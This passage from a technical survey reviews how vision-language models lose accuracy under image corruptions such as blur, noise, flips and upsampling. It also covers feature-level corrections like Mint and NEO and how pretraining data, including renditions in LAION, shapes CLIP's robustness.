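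The strangest result is for upsampling. Every model loses between 26 and 34 points when pictures are enlarged sixfold, although enlargement should remove nothing from them. *Can't Find Waldo* (2026) identifies three ways in which picture size can lower accuracy: preprocessing shrinks pictures that exceed the model's token limit, the division into tokens introduces artefacts, and the language model's attention spreads over more of the picture. All three could contribute, but they don't easily explain why models with quite different preprocessing lose almost the same amount. The benchmark's list of settings gives only the scale factor, so it doesn't show whether the code crops the enlarged pictures back to their original size. If it does, most of the content is gone and the loss is unsurprising.

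Other weaknesses differ between model families. Strong shot noise lowers the scores of Gemma 3 and InternVL3.5 by more than 12 points, but those of Qwen3-VL and Molmo2 by only 5 to 6. For images taken in poor light, switching model families could therefore help more than moving to a larger model in the same family.

### Flipped pictures and inverted colours

Seven of the changes are either applied or not, with no range of strengths. Turning the picture upside down lowers MMBench scores by an average of 10.3 points, a larger drop than 39 of the 42 strong corruptions cause. Inverting the colours lowers scores by 10.1 points and mirroring by 6.9. Removing the colour reduces them by only 3.2 points, as does swapping the red, green and blue channels.

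Part of the loss from flips and inversion comes from the scoring. Saxena and colleagues kept the original answers, which can be wrong for questions about left and right after mirroring and for questions about colour after inversion. A model that describes the altered image accurately is then marked wrong. The averages are therefore an upper estimate of how much these changes impair a model's performance.

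### Smaller losses where the image matters less

Models lose much less on MMMU-Pro than on MMBench. The most harmful change lowers a model's score by 5.6 to 14.5 points on MMMU-Pro, compared with 26.3 to 33.9 on MMBench. This is probably because models rely less on the images in MMMU-Pro and more on the wording of the questions and general knowledge. Seeing a clean image instead of no image raises scores by an average of only 11.9 points on MMMU-Pro, compared with 46.7 on MMBench.

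Qwen3-VL-4B is an extreme case. The image adds only 7.1 points to its accuracy on MMMU-Pro. Of the 133 image changes, 74% raise its score slightly, and the average across all of them is a gain of about half a point. The model looks robust to these changes because it barely uses the images.

Results with a much larger language model fit this explanation. *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* (2026) tested GLM-5.3 on MMMU-Pro, feeding it images through a separately trained connector. Noise with a standard deviation of up to a tenth of the pixel range made no clear difference to accuracy, but a standard deviation equal to the whole range cut it from 62.7% to 41.3%. Little of the picture survives at that level, so most of the remaining correct answers presumably came from the text.

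A larger loss can be a good sign. *UMM-JEPA* (2026) compared a new pretraining method with a Qwen-VL baseline by blanking out half of the image patches. The new model lost 7.3 points and the baseline lost 2.3. The paper does not present this as a robustness result, because the larger drop could mean that the new model relies more on the image. A separate test with mismatched images supports that reading, but lower robustness to missing pixels would also explain the drop.

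### Larger models and step-by-step reasoning

Larger models are slightly more robust at best. Within the three families that Saxena and colleagues tested at several sizes, a tenfold increase in parameters is associated with an average loss on MMBench 0.4 to 1.4 points smaller. Each of these trends is based on two or three models. Differences between families are larger. The 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL loses more than a tenth of its clean accuracy under 3.8% of the changes, compared with 9.0% for the 14-billion-parameter InternVL3.5.

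On MMMU-Pro, the larger Qwen3-VL models lose more than the smaller ones. This may again reflect how much they use the image, since it adds 17.0 points to the largest model's score and 7.1 to the smallest's.

Step-by-step reasoning raises accuracy on clean images but does not protect against the worst changes. Saxena and colleagues compared direct answers from two Qwen3-VL models with answers from their "Thinking" variants, which reason at length before answering.

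| Model, on MMMU-Pro | Clean accuracy | Largest loss | Accuracy after that loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B, direct | 31.5% | 7.4 | 24.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B-Thinking | 43.5% | 19.1 | 24.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, direct | 35.2% | 9.0 | 26.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | 50.0% | 23.1 | 26.9% |

Reasoning adds 12 to 15 points on clean images but less than one point at each model's worst setting. On average over all 133 changes, however, the larger Thinking model loses 3.8 points and stays well ahead of the version that answers directly. On MMBench, where clean accuracy is close to 90%, reasoning makes little difference to either figure.

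Asking an ordinary model to think step by step has a similar effect. The share of changes that lower the Qwen3-VL models' MMMU-Pro scores by more than ten points rises from 1.3% with direct answers to 6.4% with step-by-step prompting, and to 13.2% for the Thinking variants. One explanation is that longer reasoning uses more details from the picture, so there are more chances for a misread detail to spoil the answer.

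### Reading text, charts and diagrams

Tasks that depend on small details are more fragile. *Analysing the Robustness of Vision-Language-Models to Common Corruptions* (Usama, Asim and colleagues, 2025) provided early evidence of this by applying 19 corruptions at five severities to two sets of questions, TextVQA-C, which covers text in photographs, and GQA-C, which covers objects and their relationships. Defocus blur and snow harmed reading most. Frost and impulse noise (scattered black and white pixels) did the most harm on questions about objects, where motion blur had little effect. Blur can make a word unreadable while leaving an object such as a dog recognizable. The results cover a single model, LLaVA 1.5, which is now several generations old.

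*How Robust is OCR-Reasoning?* (Cheng, Wu and Chang, 2026) tested 18 systems on 812 questions that require both reading and reasoning. One part of the OCR-Robust benchmark contains documents, receipts, street scenes, handwriting and written mathematics, and the other contains charts, tables and geometry diagrams. The study applied glass blur, motion blur, elastic distortion, snow and a colour shift at three strengths each, and measured how much of its accuracy on clean images each system kept under the worst of the 15 conditions. On average, the systems kept 83% of that accuracy on the first part and 68% on the charts, tables and diagrams.

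The colour shift caused much of this difference. It moves the red, green and blue channels three to five pixels apart. At the strongest setting, several models lost more than 40% of their clean accuracy on charts, tables and diagrams. The change is partly geometric, because thin lines and small digits split into coloured copies. Swapping the three channels in place, which alters the colours far more but moves nothing, was fairly harmless on MMBench.

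A model that is more accurate than another on clean images can be less accurate on damaged ones. On charts, tables and diagrams, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking scored 78.2% with clean images and Google's Gemini 3 Flash scored 71.5%. In the worst condition, Qwen kept 62% of its clean accuracy and Gemini kept 86%, leaving them with scores of about 49% and 62%. GPT-5.2 had nearly the same clean score as Gemini but kept only 72% of it. The results for model size and reasoning resembled those on MMMU-Pro. InternVL3.5 with 14 billion parameters kept more of its accuracy than the 38-billion version, and step-by-step prompts raised clean accuracy without reliably improving accuracy in the worst condition.

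Cheng and colleagues chose their five changes because, in a pilot study, these lowered accuracy considerably and separated the models well. The pilot also included frost, fog and reduced contrast, which lowered accuracy by only 2% to 4% of its clean value. The benchmark's averages therefore overstate the loss from a randomly chosen change. But real photographs often have several faults at once. In a small test with GPT-5.1, pixelation and snow together cut accuracy from 61.6% to 49.0%, a drop almost twice the sum of their separate effects. Other pairs lowered accuracy by less than the sum of their separate effects.

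A model can sometimes infer what a damaged part of an image contains. *How Do VLMs Behave When Blind or Misled?* (2026) had models describe scientific figures with selected elements blurred. The best models lost 1 to 3 points of description quality when the rest of the figure implied what was missing, and about 8 to 10 when it didn't. Noise over the whole figure had little effect, but rotation lowered quality by an average of 19.4 points because the models left things out and attached labels to the wrong parts.

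Losses also grow when a task takes several steps. In *Towards Generalizable Visually Grounded Exploration of Household Devices* (2026), models had to operate appliances from images of their controls. Gemini 3 Flash completed 55.0% of tasks with clear images, 40.9% with moderate blur and 38.5% with strong blur. The models must read small icons and labels, and one misread button can ruin an otherwise correct sequence.

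### More recent models

Measurements of late-2026 models are less complete, and most of them cover mild or familiar damage. In *Geometric Parrots*, Jawaid, Hanif and colleagues (2026) added grain to computer-drawn scenes and asked ten commercially hosted models geometric and physical questions about them. At the heaviest grain, accuracy fell from 64.1% to 64.0% for Gemini 3.8 Flash and from 50.8% to 49.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Claude Opus 5 had the largest loss, 6.1 points, although it was the second most accurate model on clean images. Jawaid and colleagues caution against reading the small differences as a precise ranking. Grain is also an easy test, and they did not try glass blur, elastic distortion or upsampling, which hurt the open-weight models most.

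In *Seeing vs. Counting* (2026), blurring 170 diagrams or halving their resolution also made little difference to how many Gemini 3.8 Flash transcribed without a mistake. Exact transcription depends on small details, as reading a chart does, so the result suggests that at least one recent model has become much less sensitive to moderate blur. However, clean computer-drawn diagrams are easier to recover than a photograph of a crumpled receipt.

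Losses are larger for video. *GRAPE-Bench* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 open-weight models on the same questions about clean and artificially damaged clips. The models lost between 7.8 and 11.4 points on the damaged clips. Size helps somewhat here, as Qwen3.5 loses 10.4 points with 0.8 billion parameters and 7.9 with 27 billion. A newer release is not always more robust. The 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.8 loses 9.1 points, while its predecessor Qwen3.6 loses 7.8.

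The same benchmark gives a reason to be careful with artificial corruptions in general. On driving videos with synthetic rain, snow, fog and darkness, MiniCPM-V 4.5 beat the 8-billion-parameter Cosmos-Reason2 in all four conditions. On footage from real rain, snow, fog and night, Cosmos-Reason2 did better in all four. A ranking from one set may therefore not hold on the other, but the sets also differ in their scenes and questions, so the reversal does not isolate the effect of synthetic weather. He and colleagues tested proprietary models only on the real footage, where GPT-6 Luna answered 84.7% of the questions correctly in rain and 79.8% in snow. That footage has no clean version for comparison, so these results don't show how much the weather lowered accuracy.

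There is even less evidence about the strongest models. In *Hard Vision, Easy Vision*, Rasheed, Kurpath and colleagues (2026) ran GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5 and four other leading systems on 55 benchmarks. Some of these test restoring damaged images or judging image quality, but none measures how much accuracy a model loses when its images are damaged. The losses of around 30 points come from open-weight models with at most 30 billion parameters. Neither those losses nor the leading systems' high scores on clean images show how much accuracy the leading systems would lose on damaged ones.

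### Whether a model can tell that it cannot see

A wrong answer does less harm if the model indicates that it is unsure. *Are Vision Language Models Robust to Classic Uncertainty Challenges?* (Wang and Nalisnick, 2026) tested this with images that belonged to none of the expected classes and images that were inherently ambiguous. Newer and larger models did better than older ones, but they still tended to name a class, as instructed, even when none fitted. Telling the models that they could abstain helped a great deal with ordinary photographs, but it did not work for classifying galaxies, where they lacked the specialist knowledge to judge their own uncertainty. Anomalous and ambiguous images differ from corrupted ones, so the results apply to blur and noise only by analogy.

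Kim and Moon (2026), in *Do Vision-Language Models Know Their Own Visual Weaknesses?*, showed each model three sample questions with images at a given level of damage and asked how many of 100 such questions it would answer correctly. They then compared the predicted loss in accuracy with the actual loss. Most open-weight models overestimated the effect of blur, with 23 of 25 predicting too large a drop, often to zero, even though guessing alone earns some points on multiple-choice questions. Most underestimated the effect of crowded scenes, with 22 of 27 predicting nearly the same accuracy for counting 21 to 50 objects as for counting one to three.

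Kim and Moon compared each model's forecast of its own loss with a simple estimate, the average loss of the other open models. Under blur, compression, noise and covered areas, the models' own forecasts were generally less accurate than this average. The gap was smaller for recent proprietary models (2 points for GPT-6.1 Terra and 3 for Claude Sonnet 5.5) than for the typical open-weight model (about 15 points).

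The probabilities that a model assigns to its answers are more informative than its forecasts. Kim and Moon averaged these probabilities over a few questions and found that the average tracked how much accuracy that model lost at lower resolution. The method requires only a handful of questions about images with the relevant damage, without their correct answers. Someone who deploys a model on blurry or low-resolution pictures could use this method to decide when to ask for a better image, if the model's supplier makes the probabilities available.

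## What a corruption does to a model's features

Corrupting an image changes the features that the encoder computes from it. In CLIP's image vector, much of the change is common to all images with the same corruption, so a single correction can undo part of the damage. But the changes in a generative model's visual tokens have little in common, and the same kind of correction barely helps.

### Variance collapse in CLIP

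Bao, Deng and He (2025), in *Mint*, measured how CLIP's image vectors spread out at different levels of corruption. Let z̄ be the mean of all image vectors, each scaled to length 1, and z̄_c the mean for class c. With C classes, the between-class variance is

V_between = (1/C) Σ_c ‖z̄_c − z̄‖²,

the average squared distance of the class means from the overall mean. The within-class variance, V_within, is the average squared distance of the images from the mean of their own class. Classification is easiest when the classes lie far apart and each class is compact.

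Within-class and between-class variance both fell as severity increased, under all 15 ImageNet-C corruptions. Bao and colleagues call this variance collapse. The image vectors grow more alike, whether or not the images show the same thing. On CIFAR-100-C, which applies the corruptions to small images in 100 classes, they compared 76 conditions (15 corruptions at five severities, plus clean images). The correlation with accuracy was 0.98 for between-class variance and 0.86 for within-class variance. The between-class correlation was 0.95 on CIFAR-10-C and 0.93 on ImageNet-C, which they tested with other sizes of CLIP. These correlations don't prove that the collapse causes the errors, because higher severity would lower both variance and accuracy even if neither affected the other.

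To explain the collapse, Bao and colleagues use a simplified model with two equally common classes. Each image has a vector with four parts, where s is the severity of the corruption:

- a class signal, which is +μ for one class and −μ for the other
- irrelevant content such as the background, with d_irr entries that are +1 or −1 at random
- a systematic shift s·δ, the same for every image
- noise, with d_noise entries that are +s or −s at random

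The encoder scales the whole vector to length 1. With many images, the variances approach

V_between = ‖μ‖² / D and V_within = (d_irr + s²·d_noise) / D,

where D = ‖μ‖² + d_irr + s²(‖δ‖² + d_noise) is the squared length before scaling.

Take ‖μ‖² = 4, d_irr = 4, ‖δ‖² = 6 and d_noise = 2. Without corruption (s = 0), D is 8 and the between-class and within-class variances are both 4/8 = 0.50. At s = 1, D is 16, so the between-class variance falls to 4/16 = 0.25 and the within-class variance to 6/16 = 0.375. The class signal is the same size but now makes up a quarter of the vector's squared length instead of half. The average cosine between two images of the same class rises from 0.5 to 0.625. For images of different classes, it rises much more, from −0.5 to 0.125.

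In the example, random noise alone (δ = 0) would lower the between-class variance to 0.40 but raise the within-class variance to 0.60. The within-class variance falls only when ‖δ‖ is larger than √(d_noise/d_irr)·‖μ‖. Here that threshold is 1.41, and ‖δ‖ is 2.45. Bao and colleagues measured a fall in both variances, so they conclude that common corruptions add a large component that all images share.

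This model of corruption explains the geometry of the features better than it explains the classification errors. CLIP chooses a class by comparing cosines, and shrinking the class signal along with everything else doesn't change their order. The shared shift δ can change a prediction only if the text vectors differ along δ, in which case it favours the same classes in every image. Noise can also cause errors, but these vary from image to image.

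### Increasing the variance at test time

Mint, a method Bao and colleagues built on this analysis, adapts CLIP to incoming images without labels. It uses CLIP's predicted class for each image as a pseudo-label, estimates the between-class variance from these pseudo-labels, and takes one gradient step to increase that variance. The step changes only the parameters of the LayerNorm layers, which standardize each vector inside the encoder and rescale its components. In the simplified model, the step always lowers the weights on δ, because δ lengthens the vector without separating the classes. It raises the weights on μ as long as the predictions depend more on the class signal than on background and noise.

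A batch of 20 images from 1,000 classes rarely contains two of the same class, so it gives no useful estimate of the variance. Mint therefore keeps running means of the image vectors, overall and for each predicted class, and a running average of the gradients. After each batch, it resets the encoder to its original weights but keeps these averages. It also gradually moves each class's text vector towards the mean vector of the images that CLIP has assigned to that class.

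The table gives accuracies in percent, with corrupted images at the highest severity. Mint adapts to one corruption at a time in the "separate" columns and to a mixed stream of all 15 in the last column.

| Test images | Clean, CLIP | Clean, Mint | Corrupted, CLIP | Corrupted, Mint (separate) | Corrupted, Mint (mixed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 88.3 | 91.6 | 59.0 | 71.0 | 65.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | 68.4 | 74.1 | 35.8 | 44.1 | 39.8 |
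| ImageNet | 73.0 | 75.6 | 39.6 | 47.0 | 45.2 |

Mint raises accuracy by 7 to 12 points under corruption, and by nearly as much when it receives one image at a time. It processed 10,000 CIFAR-100-C images in 67 seconds, compared with 21 seconds for unmodified CLIP and 50 minutes for the most accurate competing method. Part of the accuracy gain is unrelated to corruption, because Mint also improves accuracy on clean images. On CIFAR-100, the clean gain is 5.7 points, about two thirds of the gain under corruption.

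The smaller gains on mixed streams fit the idea of a shared shift. Fog and noise presumably move the vectors in different directions, so a single adjustment can remove less. *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?* (2026) also found that adapting normalization layers works particularly well for corruptions, but that no approach was best for every kind of shift.

### Subtracting the common shift

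Murphy, Danilowski and colleagues (2025), in *NEO*, measured the shared component directly. They ran a Vision Transformer trained on ImageNet on 50,000 photographs, with and without strong Gaussian noise. The average cosine similarity between a photograph's clean and noisy features was −0.44. Subtracting the same vector from every noisy feature, the noisy mean minus the clean mean, raised it to 0.51. Adding a separate correction for each class raised it only to 0.64, so most of the improvement came from the vector that all images share.

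A deployed model has no clean copies of its corrupted inputs to compare with, so NEO subtracts just the mean of the corrupted features, on the assumption that the clean features of a well-trained classifier average roughly zero. This gave almost the same cosine, 0.49. When NEO estimated the mean from 64 unlabelled images, accuracy on ImageNet-C rose from 55.6% to 59.2%.

The last layer of a classifier gives class k the score wₖ·h + bₖ, where h is the feature. Subtracting a vector m from every feature lowers the score of class k by wₖ·m for every image, which is equivalent to changing the constant bₖ. This correction can, for example, stop a model from predicting some classes too often under fog, but it cannot restore a detail that fog has hidden in a particular image.

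Results for CLIP suggest the same thing. *Domain Recentering and Confidence-Weighted Prior Calibration for Vision-Language Models* (Seol, Shin and colleagues, 2026) groups the features of unlabelled target images with a Gaussian mixture model, which gives each image a probability of belonging to each group. It then subtracts from each image's feature the average of the group means, weighted by that image's probabilities. Separately, it estimates which classes CLIP predicts too often and lowers their scores. Neither step changes CLIP's weights.

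Over ten datasets, ranging from aircraft to satellite images, recentering alone raised average accuracy from 64.6% to 67.0%. The class correction alone raised it to 68.4%, and the two together raised it to 68.7%. Recentering therefore added little to the class correction, as one would expect if its main effect is to remove biases towards particular classes. Seol and colleagues did not test corruptions. The method requires no training, but they used labelled validation images to choose the number of groups and the strength of the subtraction.

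### Why the same correction fails on visual tokens

Piórczyński, Masarczyk and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Representation-Based Test-Time Adaptation for Multimodal LLMs*, tested whether a shared correction still works on the visual tokens of generative models. They used three models with 2 to 4 billion parameters, 765 multiple-choice questions about real-world scenes, and the usual 15 corruptions at the highest severity.

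Their main correction shifts and rescales every component x of a token's vector:

T(x) = m_clean + (σ_clean/σ_corrupted)(x − m_corrupted),

where m and σ are the mean and standard deviation of that component over many images. The clean statistics come from a set of undamaged images, and the corrupted ones from the incoming stream. The correction may depend on the token's position but is otherwise the same for every image. In its better version, Piórczyński and colleagues applied it more strongly in layers whose statistics had changed more.

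| Model | Clean accuracy | Corrupted accuracy | Gain from correction | Share of loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-2B | 62.5% | 54.4% | 1.0 | 12% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 65.6% | 53.3% | 1.1 | 9% |
| Ovis2-4B | 69.4% | 59.0% | 1.6 | 15% |

To see why so little came back, they split the change in the tokens into four parts. Let Δᵢₜ be the corrupted vector minus the clean vector for token t of image i, with N images of T tokens each. Let g be the average of Δᵢₜ over all tokens and images, pₜ the average at position t over all images, and mᵢ the average over all tokens of image i. Then

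Σᵢₜ‖Δᵢₜ‖² = NT‖g‖² + N Σₜ‖pₜ − g‖² + T Σᵢ‖mᵢ − g‖² + Σᵢₜ‖Δᵢₜ − pₜ − mᵢ + g‖².

The terms on the right are the global part, the position-specific part, the image-specific part, and a residual that varies from token to token within an image. A correction shared by all tokens can remove only the global part, while one that depends on position can also remove the position-specific part. In all three models, the residual made up the large majority of the total at every layer tested, and the global part nearly vanished in the deeper layers.

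A small example shows how this can coexist with the success of recentering in classifiers. Suppose two images have two tokens each, and each token is a single number. Corruption changes the tokens of one image by +4 and −2, and those of the other by −2 and +4. The average change is +1. Subtracting 1 from every token reduces the total squared change by only 10%, from 40 to 36. But if a classifier averages the tokens of each image, its input changes by exactly +1 for both images, so the same subtraction repairs it completely. The remaining changes of +3 and −3 cancel in the average, but a language model that reads the tokens one by one still receives them.

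Piórczyński and colleagues observed this contrast in the real models. They averaged the tokens of each image at the connector's output and trained a linear probe, which is a linear classifier, to recognize five types of scene from the averaged vectors. Corruption cut the probe's accuracy from 94.5% to 57.6%, and matching the mean and standard deviation of the averaged vectors brought it back to 84.0%. The same kind of map, applied to the individual tokens at the same place, recovered between −4% and 4% of the lost accuracy on the questions. Some of the difference may come from the task rather than the averaging, because recognizing a night drive requires less detail than answering a question about it.

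More flexible corrections did not change the outcome much. Piórczyński and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict each clean token from its corrupted version, using paired examples that a deployed system would not have. On new images it recovered 9% to 24% of the loss. The network processed only one token at a time, so the missing information probably has to come from the rest of the picture. Telling the models in the prompt that the image might be degraded and that they should rely on large shapes changed average accuracy by at most half a point.

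Restoring every token to its own clean value closes the accuracy gap by construction, because everything after the restored layer then runs as it would on the clean image. Partial restoration also helped in Qwen2.5-VL-3B under Gaussian noise, where moving each token part of the way to its clean value recovered a roughly proportional part of the lost accuracy. An approximate correction would therefore be useful, provided it was specific to each token. Adversarial adapters learn such a correction from paired clean and corrupted images, but nobody has shown how to learn one from corrupted images alone.

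### Damage is widespread, but each question needs few tokens

Piórczyński and colleagues also restored random subsets of image patches and found that they needed about a third of the patches to recover half of the loss. Choosing the patches with the largest or most variable clean values did no better than random choice. They concluded that the damage is not concentrated in any small part of the image.

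A later experiment qualifies this. Bhutani, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Predicting Image-Token Repair Boundaries in Vision-Language Models*, took questions that a model answered correctly with the clean image but wrongly with a degraded one, such as a blurred or noisy version. They used the gradient to estimate how much restoring each image token would raise the probability of the original answer, then ranked the tokens by that estimate. In four models with image encoders, restoring the top 12 to 23 tokens had half the effect of restoring all of them. Getting the same effect from randomly chosen tokens took four to 15 times as many.

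The two findings are compatible. Corruption damages tokens throughout the image, but a question about the dog's collar depends mostly on the few tokens that cover the collar. Which tokens matter changes with the question, and ranking them requires the clean image, so the ranking alone is not a repair method.

Repair also has to come early, because past a certain layer of the language model, which differs between models, restoring all the image tokens has less than half its original effect. By then the model has already moved the relevant information to the question tokens. A linear probe can still read that information from the image tokens at these later layers, even though changing those tokens no longer changes the answer. A successful probe is therefore poor evidence that a model can use the information the probe finds.

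Repairing the image before it reaches the encoder may be more promising. Bhutani and colleagues cleaned noisy images with Restormer, an image-restoration network that can estimate each damaged pixel from those around it. This recovered 57% of the answers that noise had made wrong and clean tokens could correct in LLaVA, and 70% in Qwen2-VL. The test somewhat favours Restormer, because the version they used was trained to remove this kind of noise and the percentages leave out any correct answers that the cleaning may have made wrong.

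### Recovering features and using them

Features closer to their clean values help only if the rest of the model can use them. Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Feature Fidelity*, tried to separate the features' closeness to their clean values from the model's ability to use them. They connected four language models to the same image encoder, DINOv3, through newly trained connectors. They then varied whether a recovery module processed the features first, and whether the connector was trained further on the features it would receive. The table shows the results for LLaVA-1.5 on GQA questions, averaged over clean and corrupted images.

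| Features | Connector trained on clean images | Connector trained further |
|---|---|---|
| Unprocessed | 58.99% | 59.74% |
| After the recovery module | 58.82% | 59.67% |

Training the connector helped, but the recovery module did not. Across four models and nine question sets, further training improved the results with recovered features in 33 of 36 cases. However, recovery followed by training beat training on the unprocessed features in only 10 of the 36. The largest effect was on counting questions, where the recovery module lowered LLaVA-1.5's accuracy from 54.0% to 49.0% and further training raised it to 54.7%.

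Most of these differences are small, and not all of the benefit comes from training on corrupted images. When Zhu and colleagues continued training with recovered features of clean images only, the GQA score still rose from 58.82% to 59.35%, more than half of the full gain.

A more serious problem is that the recovery module moved features away from their clean values on a sample of GQA images, lowering the average cosine from 0.988 to 0.894. The experiment shows that a connector can adapt to altered features, but it provides little evidence about whether accurate recovery would help. Another module, trained on a general image collection, brought features slightly closer to their clean values in a separate test on ImageNet. It scored 59.09% on GQA with the original connector and 59.84% after further training, both only 0.1 points above the results for unprocessed features. There was little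 to recover, since the cosine was already 0.988 before any recovery.

### What matching distributions can remove

Domain-adversarial training and related methods try to give features from different domains the same overall distribution. The results for corruptions suggest that these methods have the most to remove when features shift in a common direction. A single vector per image is therefore a much more favourable case than visual tokens, especially when all the images have the same corruption. Matching the distribution of visual tokens does not determine which value belongs to which token. Corrupted tokens could have the same distribution as clean ones even if the token over the dog's ear holds a value that belongs to the grass.

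A common direction does not guarantee a gain in accuracy either. In the generative models that Piórczyński and colleagues tested, contrast and the three kinds of noise had the largest global parts, up to 30% of the total in an early layer. The correction raised accuracy by an average of 5.7 points for reduced contrast but by less than one point for Gaussian noise. It added 3.2 points for defocus blur, even though the global part of that corruption was small.

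These experiments corrected the features of trained encoders without changing their weights. Training the encoder is a stronger intervention, because the encoder can learn to use the rest of the image to compute each token differently. The limits of a shared correction therefore do not apply directly to domain-adversarial training, but the experiments show that matching the features' averages and variances is not enough.

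A common direction is plausible for the sketches in the running example, since nearly all of them lack colour and have large areas of white paper. The method of Seol and colleagues raised CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch from 48.2% to 52.1%. It also raised accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs, so the gap between photographs and sketches narrowed only from 20.1 to 18.1 points.

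## What pretraining data contributes to robustness

CLIP attracted attention in 2021 partly because it lost relatively little accuracy on unfamiliar kinds of images. Radford and colleagues compared it with a ResNet-101, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet's labelled photographs. Both models classified 76.2% of the standard ImageNet test photographs correctly. On ImageNet-Sketch, the ResNet scored 25.2% and CLIP 60.2%. On ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, sculptures and other renditions, the ResNet scored 37.7% and CLIP 88.9%. ImageNet-R has only 200 classes, so a model can score higher there than on ImageNet. Even on ImageNetV2, which repeats the original collection procedure, the ResNet lost about 12 points and CLIP about 6.

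Several years of work on training methods had brought almost no gain on such test sets. But CLIP differed from the ResNet in many ways at once, so the result could have come from the captions, the contrastive loss, the text prompts, the size of the training set or the variety of its images.

### Captions, loss, scale or images

Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, tested these explanations one at a time by measuring effective robustness.

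To isolate the effect of captions, researchers needed images with both captions and labels. Many ImageNet pictures came from Flickr, so they retrieved the users' original titles, descriptions and tags for 463,622 of the training images. They trained one ResNet-50 on these images with the captions and CLIP's loss, and another on the same images with class labels. The caption model reached 31.5% accuracy on ImageNet and the label model 48.7%, but both followed roughly the same trend relating standard accuracy to accuracy under distribution shift. Initializing the caption model with the original CLIP's text encoder, which had already learned from 400 million captions, raised accuracy but not effective robustness.

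The reverse experiment kept a varied set of images and removed most of the language. Fang and colleagues took an encoder trained only on the images in YFCC-15M to match differently altered copies of the same image. They then trained it as a classifier on the 1.7 million images whose captions named exactly one ImageNet class. The classifier reached 35.7% accuracy on ImageNet and an average of 18.8% on the shifted sets. A CLIP model trained on all 15 million images and captions reached 37.9% and 19.9%. The two models had similar effective robustness.

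The contrastive loss did not explain the result either, since contrastive methods trained only on ImageNet pictures had little or no effective robustness. Changing the prompts affected accuracy considerably, but in over a hundred experiments it raised effective robustness only by lowering accuracy. Mixing a model's predictions with random guesses has the same effect, because guessing is equally inaccurate on both test sets.

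The remaining possible causes were the scale of the training data and the choice of images. Earlier work had found that training on a random part of a dataset lowers accuracy but leaves effective robustness unchanged. Tu, Deng and Gedeon (2024), in *Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models*, found a similar pattern in a different test, where CLIP models trained on 80 million, 400 million and 2 billion LAION images followed the same trend. More data of the same kind makes a model more accurate on both the original and shifted test sets, but it does not change the relation between the two accuracies. Fang and colleagues concluded that the variety of the training images was the main cause of CLIP's robustness.

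Shi and colleagues showed that whether YFCC models appear more robust than ImageNet models depends on the choice of standard test, which weakens the evidence from that comparison. This problem does not affect the comparison of captions with labels, because both models were trained on the same images.

Architecture may also contribute a little. *CLIMP* (2026) replaced CLIP's Transformers with Mamba, a different kind of sequence model, and trained on about 12 million image-text pairs. Average accuracy on five ImageNet variants was 2 points higher than that of the best Transformer trained for comparison. On one of these variants, ImageNet-O, the new models beat a CLIP model trained on 167 times as much data. But the 2-point average gain is small compared with the 35-point difference between CLIP and the ResNet on sketches.

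### Photographs without drawings

The variety of CLIP's pretraining data could explain its robustness in two ways. CLIP may have learned from so many different photographs that it can recognize a dog in any style, or it may simply have seen many drawings of dogs. Only the first explanation gives reason to expect CLIP to recognize dogs in a style that is missing from the web.

Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues separated them by removing the drawings (*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, 2024). They started from LAION-200M, a version of LAION-400M without near-duplicates, and labelled 19,000 of its images by hand. They labelled images with fine, realistic texture as natural, and those with flat or simplified texture, such as sketches, paintings and graphics, as renditions. A third label covered mixed and unclear cases. They used most of these labels to train classifiers that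 sorted the whole collection.

The classifiers accepted an image only above a confidence threshold that gave 98% precision on labelled validation images. This threshold excluded more than half of the genuine photographs, but few renditions were mistaken for photographs. The accepted images formed two datasets, LAION-Natural with 57 million images and LAION-Rendition with 16 million. By the same standard, at least 7.9% of LAION-200M consists of renditions, compared with 0.4% of ImageNet's training set. The test sets also contained misplaced images, which Mayilvahanan and colleagues removed.

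They then trained CLIP models from scratch on equally large sets of images. The table gives average accuracy in percent on the cleaned test sets.

| Training images | Photographs | Renditions |
|---|---|---|
| LAION-Natural only | 39.7 | 17.8 |
| LAION-Natural with 13 million images swapped for renditions | 39.0 | 40.8 |
| LAION-Natural with 16 million images swapped for renditions | 38.6 | 42.1 |
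| Random sample of LAION-200M | 37.0 | 39.6 |

Removing the renditions from the pretraining data cut accuracy on renditions by more than half and did not reduce accuracy on photographs. The ratio between the accuracy of the model trained on photographs and that of the model trained on a random sample stayed about the same from 4 million to 57 million images, so more photographs would probably not have closed the gap. The swap in the second row is the clearest evidence because it added only renditions, whereas a random sample also contains many ambiguous pictures that the strict filter removed.

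The photographs did help, since an accuracy of 17.8% is far above chance, and models trained on more photographs needed far fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy on renditions. LAION-Natural also gave as much effective robustness as the full collection on ImageNetV2, ObjectNet and ImageNet-A, which consist of photographs. Variety among photographs seems to explain CLIP's robustness to new scenes and viewpoints, but its results on sketches depend heavily on the sketches and similar pictures in its training data.

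Training on a small number of renditions gave higher accuracy on renditions than training on a far larger number of photographs. It also slightly improved accuracy on photographs, though this benefit soon levelled off as more renditions were added. The best overall results came from a mixture with a large share of both. The paper's text gives the best ratio of renditions to photographs as between 1:3 and 1:1, but a figure caption gives it as between 1:1 and 3:1, so only 1:1 fits both ranges.

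In an earlier experiment, some of the same researchers removed from CLIP's training data the images that closely resembled the test images, and CLIP still did well on sketches and renditions. That result had seemed to conflict with the later findings, but when Mayilvahanan and colleagues ran their classifiers on the reduced set, they found that at least 6.4% of it, or millions of images, still consisted of renditions.

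### Sketches of cats and sketches of dogs

A pretraining set may contain a style without containing every class in that style. *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2025) examines this case. In terms of this report's running example, the question is whether a model that has seen photographs of cats and dogs and sketches of cats can recognize a sketch of a dog.

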